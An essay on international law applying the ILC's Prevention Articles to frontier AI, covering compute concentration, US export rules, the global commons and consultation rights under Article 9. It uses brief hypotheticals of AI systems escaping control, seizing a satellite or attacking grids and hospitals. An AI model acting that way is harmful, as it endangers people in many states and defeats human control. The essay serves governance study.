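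Chesterman (2021) warns in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that linking a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction may be impossible. That seems too pessimistic about training, which needs a large data centre. The warning is more convincing for the copies in D, since the hospitals may see only hostile traffic from many countries at once. Proving afterwards which copy did the damage is a separate difficulty.

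The Articles therefore identify a state of origin at every step, but these states are less and less able to prevent the harm. Before the release or theft, B can stop the model by refusing one permit. Afterwards, C, D and any other state with suitable computers would all have to act, and a state that shut down every copy on its own territory would still be exposed to copies elsewhere.

### Where companies train and host frontier models

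Of the four states in the example, almost any country could be D, but the same may not be true of A or B. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses a database of notable models to compare countries' shares of the computing power used to train frontier models. As of August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The chart assigns each model to its developer's country, so it shows which countries are likely to be state A, but not which are likely to be state B.

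AI chips are similarly concentrated. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to trace where chips end up. By its estimates, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The other 190 or so countries share the remaining 18% or so.

The largest sites are more concentrated than the chips as a whole. In Epoch AI's list of large AI data centres, the five with the most computing power are all in the United States. The table gives each site's capacity as the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would provide the same computing power.

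| Data centre | Owner | US state | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Tennessee | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Texas | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Indiana | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Ohio | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Georgia | 769,000 |

The list is incomplete and may omit some large foreign sites. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database, in which most sites are American, covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. What researchers know about China still suggests that the American lead is real. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that China had three of the 60 largest, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

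The problem of dividing duties between A and B hardly arises at these five American sites, because the United States would be the state of origin whether a lawyer relied on the location of the data centre, the nationality of its owner or the nationality of the developer. OpenAI uses Oracle's data centre in Abilene and Anthropic uses Amazon's in New Carlisle, but all four companies are American.

The problem does arise for Chinese developers, who have rented computing power abroad because the United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American export controls generally allowed customers in China to use cloud computing located elsewhere. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from American-designed chips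 in Southeast Asian data centres, some of them in Malaysia. If one of those customers trained a dangerous model in Malaysia, the Articles would make Malaysia the state of origin, even if no Malaysian had helped design the model.

Malaysia might have trouble tracking the chips on its territory. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. A government that cannot count the servers leaving its ports will also struggle to identify a hazardous training run, which is the first thing due diligence would require.

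### The American rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026 the United States introduced a rule on this kind of remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies covered by the rule. A company is covered if it has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.

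Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. The threshold also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between small sites.

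In the Megaspeed case, the Articles would point to Malaysia, where the computers run, while the American rule would point to China, because the licence depends mainly on where the customer has its headquarters. They differ partly because the ILC wanted to find a government that could regulate the site, whereas the United States wants to deny computing power to its rivals. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by citing the danger that foreign militaries and intelligence services will use advanced models, for instance to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, rather than the danger of an accident.

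The rule nonetheless weakens one excuse state A might offer, that it has no practical means of supervising a training run in another country. The United States now claims the power to decide which foreign companies may rent American chips in a third country, and a state's authority over its own company is usually much less controversial. But the United States can enforce its rule because the world depends on American chip technology, and few other home states have anything comparable.

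The rule requires a licence for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts chips going to companies with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter reports them. This exemption makes the rule a poor substitute for the duty of prevention, because an American developer could build a cluster in Malaysia without its own government assessing what a model trained there might do to anyone else.

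The US Bureau of Industry and Security also plans to monitor host countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on their chip supplies. In practice, the United States expects Malaysia to watch what happens in its data centres, as due diligence would require, but enforces this through trade restrictions rather than consultations between equals.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also removed a separate export classification for AI model weights, which the previous administration created in January 2025 but the government never enforced. The new controls therefore apply mainly to chips, which matter most during training, and leave out the weights that thieves would carry across the border afterwards.

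### Present sources, potential sources and exposed states

States fall into three groups by their role in the risk. Present sources are those where companies now develop or train frontier models, chiefly the United States and China. A country such as Malaysia joins them whenever a foreign developer trains a frontier model there. Potential sources have enough chips to host frontier training, or to modify or run a model that someone else has trained. The remaining states have no frontier developer and no large cluster of chips, so they are only exposed to harm that starts elsewhere, such as a pathogen or a cyberattack.

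The number of potential sources depends on how much computing power a dangerous use would need. The American government set its threshold at about 760 H100s, a level it considers useful for training or running advanced models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put Google's holdings at around 5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. If 18% of that is outside the United States and China, the other countries have about 3.6 million, enough for more than 4,500 clusters at the threshold, though the chips are unevenly distributed. A cluster of 760 could run copies of an existing model but could not train one to rival those from Colossus 2.

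Most states probably remain in the exposed group. Liu and Turobov cover the whole supply chain, from materials and chip packaging to finished models, and profile only 47 countries and territories. Their list suggests that few states have a significant place in the industry, though it is not a complete count of potential sources, and some of the countries on it contribute little to AI itself.

A state can become a potential source without building anything, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, any country that already has enough chips can run it. How soon this happens depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. A shorter lag also gives governments less time to learn what a model can do before copies spread. Chesterman wrote in 2021 that most states could not yet turn AI into a weapon, but that the technical gap would not last long for weapon systems.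 The ability to train frontier models is spreading more slowly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so Chinese chips are unlikely to give many other countries the means to train such models soon.

AI exposes every country to risk from a few sources, whereas every country contributes to climate change. Countries emit very unequal amounts of greenhouse gases, but the emissions add up, so each country's restraint helps a little and no country can prevent the harm alone. A single AI model might be enough to cause a catastrophe, while a country that neither trains nor runs advanced models adds almost nothing to the danger. The governments of the United States and China could therefore together prevent a much larger share of the risk than any two governments could for climate change, if their rivalry allowed it. But strict rules in one of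 the two countries would not protect anyone from a reckless developer in the other.

Concentration also leaves the exposed states with little to bargain with. A country that trains no frontier models cannot offer to train fewer, whereas a small country can offer to cut its own emissions if others cut theirs. The source states have some reason to be careful because their own people would suffer too, but the United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's population. If the harm fell evenly, roughly four out of five victims would live in countries whose governments had no power over the permit.

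## Why do the Articles leave out the global commons, and does that matter for AI?

The Articles impose no duty to prevent damage that stays in the global commons, such as the high seas, the deep seabed and outer space. Customary law does, and the ICJ confirmed this in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which says that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas that no state controls (cited in Brunnée and Schrijver 2023, *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*). The ILC was aware of this wider duty, because it based Article 3 on Principle 21 of the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, which covers damage in both places. It still limited the article to damage to other states.

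### Barboza's proposals

As special rapporteur from 1985 to 1996, Julio Barboza drafted the ILC's texts on the subject and tried to include the commons. In his sixth report (International Law Commission, 1990), he asked whether international law attached any consequences to environmental damage beyond national jurisdiction. He found almost no precedents, apart perhaps from a 1988 convention on mining in Antarctica. General international law seemed not to cover such damage unless it affected states or their nationals, and he thought this should change.

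Barboza had a model to work from. His *Sixth Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1990) quotes a rule that legal experts had drafted for the World Commission on Environment and Development. The rule would have required a state to ensure compensation for substantial harm from a hazardous activity, whether the harm occurred in another state or "in an area beyond the limits of national jurisdiction".

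Barboza nevertheless saw several obstacles. Winds and currents disperse pollution over vast areas with few people and little property, so nobody could reliably measure the damage. Often nobody could identify the state of origin either, since the gases that warm the atmosphere come from millions of factories, power plants, homes and cars. There was also, by definition, no affected state, since the ordinary rules would already have applied if there had been one.

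He proposed to overcome the last obstacle with a legal fiction. Every party to the future treaty would count as an affected state whenever an activity harmed a collective interest that the treaty expressly protected, such as the environment of the commons. He took the idea from the ILC's separate draft on state responsibility, which let any party to a treaty complain of a breach if the treaty expressly protected the parties' collective interests. To avoid having to measure the damage, he suggested fixed limits on the release of particular substances. A release above the limit would count as harm without proof that it had injured anyone, and any party could then demand consultations.

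The same draft had two procedural rules that would have suited frontier AI better than the final text does. Draft Article 11 also obliged the source state to notify a competent international organization if the effects might reach more than one state, or if it could not determine which states they would reach. Draft Article 14 let any of the states concerned call a joint meeting of them all. The final Articles contain neither rule, so it is unclear whether a government could meet 192 requests for consultations with one conference.

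Some of Barboza's colleagues supported regulating the commons, but not as part of this topic. According to the International Law Commission's *2227th Meeting* (1991), one member who was wholly in favour of regulation thought the commons would suit a separate study. Barboza raised the question again in 1996, without success. Pemmaraju gives two reasons for leaving the commons out. First, governments already protected them by prohibiting particular substances or activities, as in a 1954 convention on oil pollution and the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A state that broke such a ban would have acted unlawfully, whereas the ILC's topic was harm caused by lawful activities. Second, damage to the commons that had no measurable physical effects on people, property or resources in some state did not fit a topic concerned with liability. The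 ILC had based its 1996 draft partly on the principle that the victim of transboundary harm should not have to bear the entire loss, and damage to the open ocean alone has no such victim.

The second reason became much weaker once the ILC separated prevention from compensation, because a government can take precautions against an oil spill in mid-ocean without knowing whom it would have to pay afterwards. But Pemmaraju, Barboza's successor, was trying to finish a project that had been on the agenda for almost twenty years, and he kept the narrow scope. The International Law Commission (1998) defined transboundary harm in words that the final Article 2(c) repeats, and explained that territory, jurisdiction and control marked the boundaries between the source state and the affected state.

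Governments then had a chance to object, and the United Nations' *International liability for injurious consequences* (2000) collects the first five replies. The Netherlands deplored the absence of a duty to prevent damage to common areas. It connected this gap with a practical problem the ILC had acknowledged, that a source state may be unable to identify every state its activity could affect. For example, a poison released far out at sea may drift to any of several coasts or to none. France agreed that the draft was restrictive but thought it "not self-evident" that the ILC should broaden it. Turkey worried instead that the draft would blur the separate legal regimes that govern national territory, the high seas and outer space. The ILC did not change the definition.

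### The scope of Article 2(c)

Article 2(c) covers harm in another state's territory or "in other places under the jurisdiction or control" of that state. France took these other places to include a coastal state's continental shelf, exclusive economic zone and oil platforms, and asked the ILC to leave out movable objects such as ships and aircraft. The ILC's final commentary nevertheless expressly includes damage to another state's ships or platforms on the high seas.

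Harm in another state's territory is transboundary whatever route it takes to get there. Brunnée and Schrijver give the example of a state that loses land to rising seas caused by other states' greenhouse gas emissions. The emissions do their damage through the atmosphere and the ocean, but the loss is transboundary harm because it occurs in the state's own territory. The table applies the definition to several kinds of damage from an activity in state A.

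| Damage | Does it count under Article 2(c)? |
|---|---|
| Poisoned wells in state B | Yes |
| An oil slick that crosses the high seas to B's coast | Yes |
| A wrecked ship or platform of B's on the high seas | Yes, and the commentary gives both as examples |
| A wrecked satellite of B's | Probably, by analogy with ships |
| Dead marine life on the high seas, with no measurable effect on any state | No |
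| Poisoned wells in A itself | No |

The exclusion is legally narrow but could leave out a great deal of damage. Barboza observed that the commons are so large and empty that harm to them must generally be tremendous before it affects any state.

### Later rules for the environment

The ILC partly filled the gap in 2021 with its Guidelines on the Protection of the Atmosphere. As Brunnée and Schrijver explain, the guidelines cover both atmospheric pollution, which drifts from one state into another like the fumes from Trail, and atmospheric degradation, a global problem such as ozone loss or climate change. However, the ILC described the customary duty to prevent global degradation as "still somewhat unsettled" and took no position on whether a state owes it to the international community as a whole.

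The Institute of International Law, an association of scholars and judges whose resolutions do not bind states, went further at its Rabat session in August 2025. Its *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) adapts much of the ILC's scheme. It requires due diligence, and its definition of risk, like the Articles', includes a low probability of disaster. Brunnée and Schrijver were the rapporteurs, and Pemmaraju, who had kept the commons out of the Articles, belonged to the Institute's commission that worked on the text.

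If there are plausible indications that a proposed activity may harm the environment of the global commons, the state must ensure that the risk is assessed before the activity goes ahead. If the assessment shows a risk, or the state learns of one in some other way, the state must notify "all other States" and give them the relevant information. This applies to existing activities as well as new ones. The state must also consult in good time and in good faith on how to prevent the harm. It may notify and consult through existing treaties and competent international organizations, so it need not deal with each government separately. Where the harm could be serious or irreversible, the consultations must also cover precautionary measures.

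| | Prevention Articles | Rabat resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm would occur | In another state, or in places under its jurisdiction or control | High seas, deep seabed, and atmosphere outside national airspace |
| What must be at risk | People, property or the environment | The environment only |
| Whom the source state notifies | Affected states | All other states |
| Waiting period after notification | Up to six months | None specified |
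| Exception for security and trade secrets | Yes, in Article 14 | None |
| Compulsory fact-finding | Yes, in Article 19 | None |

The notification rule solves the problem the Netherlands raised, because a government that must notify everyone does not have to predict where a poison will drift. But the resolution does less than the Articles to delay a project. It requires consultations without setting a period during which the source state must postpone its decision, and it leaves out the commission that could establish the facts if governments disagreed about the danger.

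Under Article 7 of the resolution, the duties are obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to the international community as a whole. Any state may therefore invoke another's responsibility for a breach, even if it has suffered no harm itself. The Institute of International Law thus dropped the requirement of an affected state, which Barboza had needed a fiction to meet. This matters on the high seas, where there might otherwise be no state entitled to complain.

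The resolution would do very little about frontier AI. It defines the environment as natural elements such as water, air, soil, animals and plants, and the areas it lists do not include outer space or Antarctica. It could in principle cover the effect on the global atmosphere of emissions from a data centre's gas turbines, but it would not cover a cyberattack by a model trained there.

### AI damage outside every state

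The gravest AI harms, such as an engineered pandemic, would occur almost entirely inside states. The Articles can therefore cover these harms despite omitting the commons, provided the harms also meet the separate test of physical consequences in Article 1. The omission still excludes damage to orbits, oceans and perhaps shared digital systems.

Suppose an AI system takes control of a satellite and steers it into one that belongs to state B. B's loss probably counts under Article 2(c), because a state keeps jurisdiction over the satellites it registers, much as it does over ships that fly its flag. The danger that debris from the collision poses to other states' working satellites should count for the same reason, but the loss of an orbit that nobody was using yet would not. A country that hoped to launch its first satellite into that orbit in ten years would have no claim under the Articles,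 and the Rabat resolution would not help it either.

Damage to the open ocean would stay outside the Articles for longer, but perhaps not for very long. If someone used a model to design a microbe that killed plankton, the first deaths might all occur on the high seas. But fish that feed coastal populations depend on plankton, so the source state could hardly claim that no other state was at risk. Even if it could, the general duty that the ICJ confirmed in 1996 would still apply. Only the Articles' detailed procedures would be missing, and the Rabat resolution offers a substitute for some of those.

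Digital infrastructure is harder to classify. Brunnée and Schrijver mention scholars who count the internet and software code among the commons, and note that "global commons" is not an exact legal term. But almost all the machines that make up the internet are in the territory of some state. If a model inserted a flaw into a free software library used throughout the world, the computers that failed would be in identifiable countries, even though the library itself has no location. If hostile software disabled a cable on the deep seabed and this halted factories in state B, that state would suffer harm whether or not any state had jurisdiction over the cable. The ILC's commentary lists industry among the things in which a state can suffer a real detrimental effect.

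Some damage to shared digital systems has no such location. People in every country might at once stop trusting software updates, or become unable to tell genuine recordings from false ones. The main legal obstacle is that Article 1 requires physical consequences, so extending the Articles to the commons would make no difference.

### Extinction as a sum of national losses

If an AI system killed everyone, nearly all the deaths would occur on some state's territory. A defender of the Articles could therefore argue that extinction is only the sum of some 190 national disasters, each a "disastrous" harm under Article 2. Barboza's 1990 position supports this view. He wrote that harm matters in law only to the extent that it affects people, and that even damage to the commons affects them through the states they belong to.

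This argument is convincing on whether the Articles apply. A government that licensed a training run with a real chance of ending human life could not escape its duties under them by arguing that the victim would be humanity, which is not a state.

It is much less convincing as an account of how much is at stake. The Articles do not cover deaths in the state of origin, so an assessment of an American training run could leave out about 340 million Americans, and one of a Chinese run could leave out about 1.4 billion people in China. Those people would have to rely on their own government's human rights duties.

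Even if the sum included everyone alive, it would still be incomplete. One disaster might kill all ten million inhabitants of state B and spare the rest of the world, while another might kill everybody everywhere. After the first, B's emigrants would still be alive, other people could preserve its language, and someone might eventually resettle the land, but the second would leave nobody to do so. If every government reported only the deaths on its own territory, B would report ten million in both cases. Adding up all the reports would give the total number of deaths without showing that the second disaster had made recovery impossible.

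The governments might also never add up the reports. Suppose a run in A has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, B has 10 million people, and eight billion people live outside A. The expected loss is then 1,000 lives in B and about 800,000 outside A. A's assessment under Article 7 should cover all of these expected deaths. But if A then consults B alone, the two governments may weigh the model's full benefits to A against only the 1,000 expected deaths in B. A joint meeting of all the affected states, which Barboza's draft provided for, would make the larger figure harder to overlook.

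Future generations raise a further difficulty. The Articles protect "persons" without saying when they must live, so a pathogen that persisted in wildlife and infected children born in B decades later would cause harm in B. The Rabat resolution is more explicit about time, since its definition of risk includes long-term impacts and its preamble invokes the common interest of present and future generations. The ICJ said in 1996 that the environment represents the health of human beings, "including generations unborn". These texts help people who will be born into a damaged world and will have a government to represent them.

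Extinction would prevent later generations from being born. Philosophers disagree about whether never existing can harm someone, and a lawyer who shared Barboza's view that harm must affect people would struggle to count people who were never born. But the law does not always need a victim to prevent a loss. Barboza himself mentioned hunting laws, which use closed seasons and quotas to save species from extinction and impose penalties that need not be proportional to the harm. A treaty could protect the human species on a similar basis, without anyone having to put a value on lives that had not begun.

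### Common areas and common interests

A common area is a place outside every state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. A common interest is a stake that all states share in something, wherever it is. The two often coincide, as in the health of the oceans, but not always. Brunnée and Schrijver discuss a state that destroys a rainforest on its own territory on such a scale that the global climate changes. Every state has an interest in what happens to the forest, but it is not a common area, and states have consistently resisted attempts to treat resources on their territory as legally common.

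Frontier AI is like the rainforest in this respect, because the data centre and nearly all the potential victims are in some state's territory. If the ILC had accepted the Dutch criticism in 2000 and added a duty to protect common areas, the Articles would apply to frontier AI almost exactly as they do now.

Barboza's proposal could have made more difference, because it depended on collective interests that the parties chose to protect. His example was the environment of the commons, but the idea was not limited to places without a sovereign. Governments could also have agreed that they had a collective interest in preventing engineered pandemics or the loss of control over AI systems.

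Such an interest would add less to states' rights for a risk that all states share than for damage to the high seas. The Rabat resolution allows every state to complain about such damage because it may have no victim among states. With a shared risk, every state is already an affected state and can ask for consultations on its own behalf.

A common interest would be more useful when the danger was concentrated. Suppose a model trained in state A could disable the power grid of state B but no other country's, and B depended on A for loans and weapons. B might decide not to object, and under the Articles no other government could object in its place, because none would be an affected state. If the parties had a common interest in preventing such attacks, a third state could take up the matter. It could also do so if B stayed silent in exchange for cheap access to the model. The drawback is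 that governments with nothing at risk could also use the procedure to harass a rival's AI industry.

A common interest could also make complaints easier to prove. At present, a state that makes a request under Article 11 needs evidence of a danger to itself. If the duty were owed to all states, evidence of a danger to anyone would be enough. A government with few AI experts could then rely on another country's evidence, even if it concerned a danger only to that country.

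States would probably have to create this interest by treaty. When the ILC proposed rights based on collective interests in the 1980s, it included only interests that a multilateral treaty expressly protected, because it thought that states' recognition of such interests was still limited. Governments that object to calling a forest common property would object at least as strongly to describing their data centres that way, but they could accept a shared duty without accepting that description. A duty to protect the oceans does not change who owns or governs a coastal factory. A duty owed to all states to prevent an AI catastrophe would likewise leave the data centre, the model and the permit decision with the state of origin.

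## Can affected states stop a dangerous activity under Article 9?

An affected state cannot stop an activity by refusing its consent. It can require the state of origin to consult it and can sometimes obtain a pause, but the state of origin decides whether to permit the activity. The ILC designed this rule for projects such as dams and chemical works, where a court or a later agreement can often correct a bad decision. Neither could correct a decision to permit an AI training run that caused irreversible harm worldwide.

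### The three paragraphs of Article 9

Under paragraph 1, any of the states concerned may ask for consultations, before the permit is granted or while the activity is under way. The International Law Commission gave the paragraph a wide scope, so B could ask merely because A's notification was unclear. The states must look for "acceptable solutions", meaning preventive measures that both sides accept, usually in some form of agreement. They should first seek measures that avoid the risk, and settle for reducing it only if they find none.

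The states must also agree at the outset how long the consultations will last. Britain proposed this in comments the United Nations collected in 2000, borrowing the wording from a European convention on environmental assessment. Britain also wanted the ILC to bar the state of origin from authorizing the activity before the consultations ended, but the ILC did not add that rule. Article 8 makes A wait only for B's reply, and for six months at most. Paragraph 3 mentions authorization only after consultations have failed, so a government that authorized the activity during them would still be in a weak legal position, though an express ban would have left less room for argument.

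Paragraph 2 requires the states to base their solution on an equitable balance of interests. If they find no solution, paragraph 3 allows A to authorize the activity, but A must take B's interests into account and B keeps whatever other rights it has. The ILC described A's remaining duty as one of "self-regulation", which is accurate because Article 9 does not appoint anyone to check how A weighed B's interests.

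Both sides must consult in good faith. The ILC relied on the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment, in which the ICJ held that negotiations are not meaningful when either side insists on its own position without considering any change. The source state therefore cannot treat the consultations as a formality. But an affected state may also appear to be negotiating in bad faith if it demands that a training run be cancelled and refuses to discuss anything less, even if it sincerely believes no safeguard could make the run safe enough.

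The ILC refused to give affected states a veto for two reasons. The activities are lawful and normally important to the economic development of the state of origin, and an affected state with a veto could block them by negotiating in bad faith. The ILC took the second reason from the Lake Lanoux arbitration.

### Lake Lanoux

Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, drains into the Carol, a river that flows into Spain. France wanted to dam the lake, raise its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres and divert the water down the other side of the mountains to generate electricity. Spain argued that an 1866 boundary treaty and its additional act required France to get Spain's agreement first.

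The Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) traces the dispute back to 1917. In 1920 the French foreign ministry accepted that a diversion needed Spain's agreement, but France later changed its position. In 1953 it planned to return only as much water as Spanish users needed and to pay compensation. Spain asked for a meeting of engineers from both countries. By January 1954 France had instead adopted a plan to return all the diverted water through a tunnel to the Carol above the Puigcerdà canal. Spain still objected, and further talks in 1955 did not settle the matter.

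In November 1957 the tribunal in *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* ruled that France could carry out the plan without Spain's agreement. It reasoned that a duty to obtain agreement would amount to a "right of veto". France could then lose its right to act on its own territory because of the "unconditional and arbitrary opposition of another State". The tribunal still required genuine consultations. According to Pemmaraju, it also held that the threatened state is the sole judge of whether it needs information about a project to protect its interests.

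France and Spain then signed an agreement in July 1958, eight months after the award, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to Lake Lanoux* (1971). Its preamble, reproduced in *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*, cites the proposals France made in December 1955. Spain had no veto, so France did not need this agreement, but the plan Spain eventually accepted was much better for its farmers than the 1953 plan.

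The case is a weak precedent for dangerous activities. Spain was going to get all its water back, and the tribunal noted that nobody had clearly alleged an abnormal risk from the works. A tribunal can easily deny a state a veto over a project that would do it little or no harm. This one did not have to decide whether France could have gone ahead alone if the dam had threatened to flood Puigcerdà.

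### Pulp Mills

The *Pulp Mills* case concerned two mills that Uruguay authorized, in 2003 and 2005, on the River Uruguay, which forms its border with Argentina. The developer of one mill later abandoned the site. Under their 1975 treaty, Uruguay should first have informed the two countries' joint river commission, which would have made a preliminary assessment. As Pemmaraju recounts, Uruguay should also have sent Argentina the environmental assessment before deciding whether the project was environmentally viable.

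The ICJ held that Uruguay could not authorize the mills or start building them until the negotiations ended, and Uruguay had done both before then. Once the negotiating period ended in February 2006 without agreement, Uruguay could go ahead at its own risk, without waiting for the Court to decide the case.

In 2006, Argentina asked the Court for an interim order to stop the construction. The judges refused by fourteen votes to one because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat of irreparable damage. The remaining mill opened in November 2007. In its April 2010 judgment, the Court declined to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill.

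This outcome was tolerable because inspectors could keep measuring the mill's discharges and Uruguay could make the company change its equipment if necessary. The Court also told both countries to keep cooperating through the river commission. Its refusal of an interim order offers some encouragement to states that fear an AI catastrophe, because the Court refused it for lack of the kind of damage they fear. But they would have to prove that the danger was imminent, which would be difficult when experts disagree so widely about its probability.

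Affected states would also need a court with jurisdiction. Argentina could sue because the 1975 treaty let the ICJ hear such disputes. Neither the United States nor China, the main current sources of frontier AI, accepts the Court's general compulsory jurisdiction.

### The rights that affected states keep

Article 3 still applies after consultations fail, so A must take all appropriate measures whether or not B agrees. The ILC explained that minimizing a risk means reducing the possibility of harm "to the lowest point". If no available safeguard could reduce the risk of a training run to an acceptable level, Article 3 arguably requires A to refuse the permit.

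The Netherlands raised a related question in 2000. The Articles cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm and those with a high probability of other significant harm, and the Dutch government asked about activities with a high probability of disastrous harm. It suspected that the ILC had left these out because they would already be unlawful. On that view, no state would be free to authorize a training run that was likely to end in catastrophe, so other states would not need a veto. But A makes the first estimate of the probability, and the Articles set no threshold between "low" and "high".

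The ILC's June 2001 draft put a greater burden of proof on the state of origin, here A, than on the states that complained, but the final commentary leaves this out.

Suspension under Article 11(3) is the closest affected states come to a power to stop an activity. The 1998 version, which the United Nations published with the ILC's commentary, required the source state to suspend the activity for six months where appropriate, unless the states agreed otherwise. One ILC member called the period arbitrary. France wanted to delete the whole paragraph because it presumed that a state which had failed to notify was acting in bad faith. If the paragraph stayed, France suggested replacing six months with a "reasonable period". The ILC kept the paragraph and made that change.

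The right to ask for suspension has a large gap. Article 11 applies only when A has sent no notification, so a state that A has properly notified gets the six-month wait under Article 8 but no right to ask for a pause afterwards. The text also does not settle who decides when suspension is "appropriate". Pausing a training run would be practical, because developers save copies of a partly trained model and can resume from them. The idle chips would be expensive, though, and a pause would be useless once a developer had published the weights.

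Affected states can also insist on a fact-finding commission under Article 19. Such commissions can usually hold hearings, examine witnesses and visit the site, so they could learn a good deal about a developer's safety tests. But the procedure begins only after consultations have failed, and A does not have to stop the activity in the meantime.

Paragraph 3 of Article 9 preserves rights under other international law and under domestic law. For example, residents of B might go to A's courts, or B might rely on a separate treaty. The UN Security Council could in theory order a halt to a training run it considered a threat to international peace. But the two governments most likely to license such a run, the United States and China, are permanent members of the Council and could each veto the order.

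### The criticisms of 2000

Britain supported the general duty of prevention in Article 3 but feared that the drafts of Articles 9 and 10 would undermine it. If a source state must prevent significant harm, and must also negotiate a balance between that harm and its own benefits, it could argue that the balance excuses it from full prevention. Britain assumed that the consultations were meant only to help states choose among measures that would satisfy Article 3, and asked the International Law Commission (ILC) to say so in the text. The ILC replied in the commentary that Articles 3, 9 and 10 form a "harmonious ensemble", which does not settle whether a negotiated balance can excuse a state from full prevention.

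The British reading is much safer for frontier AI because it would prevent A from offering other states cheap access to its model in return for accepting weaker safeguards than Article 3 requires. On the other reading, A and the governments it consulted could negotiate those safeguards.

The Netherlands drew attention to a dissenting ILC member, who thought that if consultations failed, good faith required an impartial fact-finding commission before any unilateral decision to proceed. The Dutch government replied that an inquiry at that stage should be separate from the one for settling disputes. It also wanted fact-finders to be able to propose a settlement, and states to be able to demand a commission after three months instead of six. The ILC kept the six-month wait and did not provide for a separate inquiry. But Article 19 partly meets the Dutch request on settlements, since the commission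 reports recommendations as well as findings.

Turkey made the opposite objection. It controls the headwaters of the Tigris and the Euphrates, and it had voted against the Watercourses Convention in 1997 because it thought the treaty gave other states something "tantamount to a veto right". It told the ILC that a mechanism requiring the prior consent of all states concerned had no precedent in customary law. The draft contained no such mechanism, and its commentary expressly ruled out a veto for affected states. Turkey nevertheless saw one in the duty to notify and consult, which suggests that some governments would strongly resist an actual consent rule.

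Turkey also complained that countries that had already industrialized would only have to manage their existing plants with due diligence, while developing countries would face the whole procedure for each new plant. The ILC reduced this inequality by requiring authorization for existing activities too. A country trying to build its first frontier model could still complain that it had to consult the rest of the world when the leading developers never did.

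### A training run with a small chance of catastrophe

Suppose A's assessment finds that a planned training run has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. A notifies the other 192 UN members, and 60 of them ask for consultations. They agree to consult for four months. Some want the run cancelled, while A offers extra tests and a pause halfway through. The table shows what would happen if the talks failed and the run then took four months.

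| Month | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A sends out its notification and assessment |
| 6 | The deadline for replies passes and consultations begin |
| 10 | Consultations fail and A authorizes the run |
| 14 | The run ends |
| 16 | Affected states can first insist on a fact-finding commission |
| 19 | If the nominees have not chosen a chairperson, a party can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one |

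The ten-month delay before the run starts is long for an industry that releases new models every few months, and the affected states could use it to win better safeguards. But A knows when the delay ends and can wait. The inquiry that might show whether A's estimate was too low cannot start until two months after the run ends. A finding that the model was dangerous might still keep A from releasing it, but would come too late if the developer had lost control of the model during training.

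### Proceeding "at its own risk"

Under an earlier version of Article 9, in the International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996), a state that failed to reach agreement could proceed with the activity, but "at its own risk". The same phrase covered a state that let an existing plant keep running while the operator applied for a permit.

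The ILC intended the phrase to link later talks about compensation to the decision to proceed, and to leave open any claim under the law of state responsibility. It thought that without some mention of possible repercussions, a state allowing an unlicensed plant to keep running would have no incentive to comply promptly. Some members wanted to delete the words because they seemed to make the state liable for any damage. Others replied that the words only kept the possibility of liability open.

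The phrase mattered because of the compensation provisions elsewhere in the 1996 draft. Significant harm would "give rise to compensation or other relief", and the two states would negotiate the amount, considering how well A had carried out its duties of prevention and how much it had gained from the activity. A could therefore ignore B's objections, but it might have to compensate B if the activity caused significant harm. The ILC removed the phrase from the 1998 draft, which had no chapter on compensation, but the idea reappeared in *Pulp Mills*.

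This logic still works for an AI disaster of limited size. If a model from A disabled hospitals in a dozen countries, their governments could still claim compensation and A could still pay it, although A might dispute the claims for years. The prospect of paying could make A more careful.

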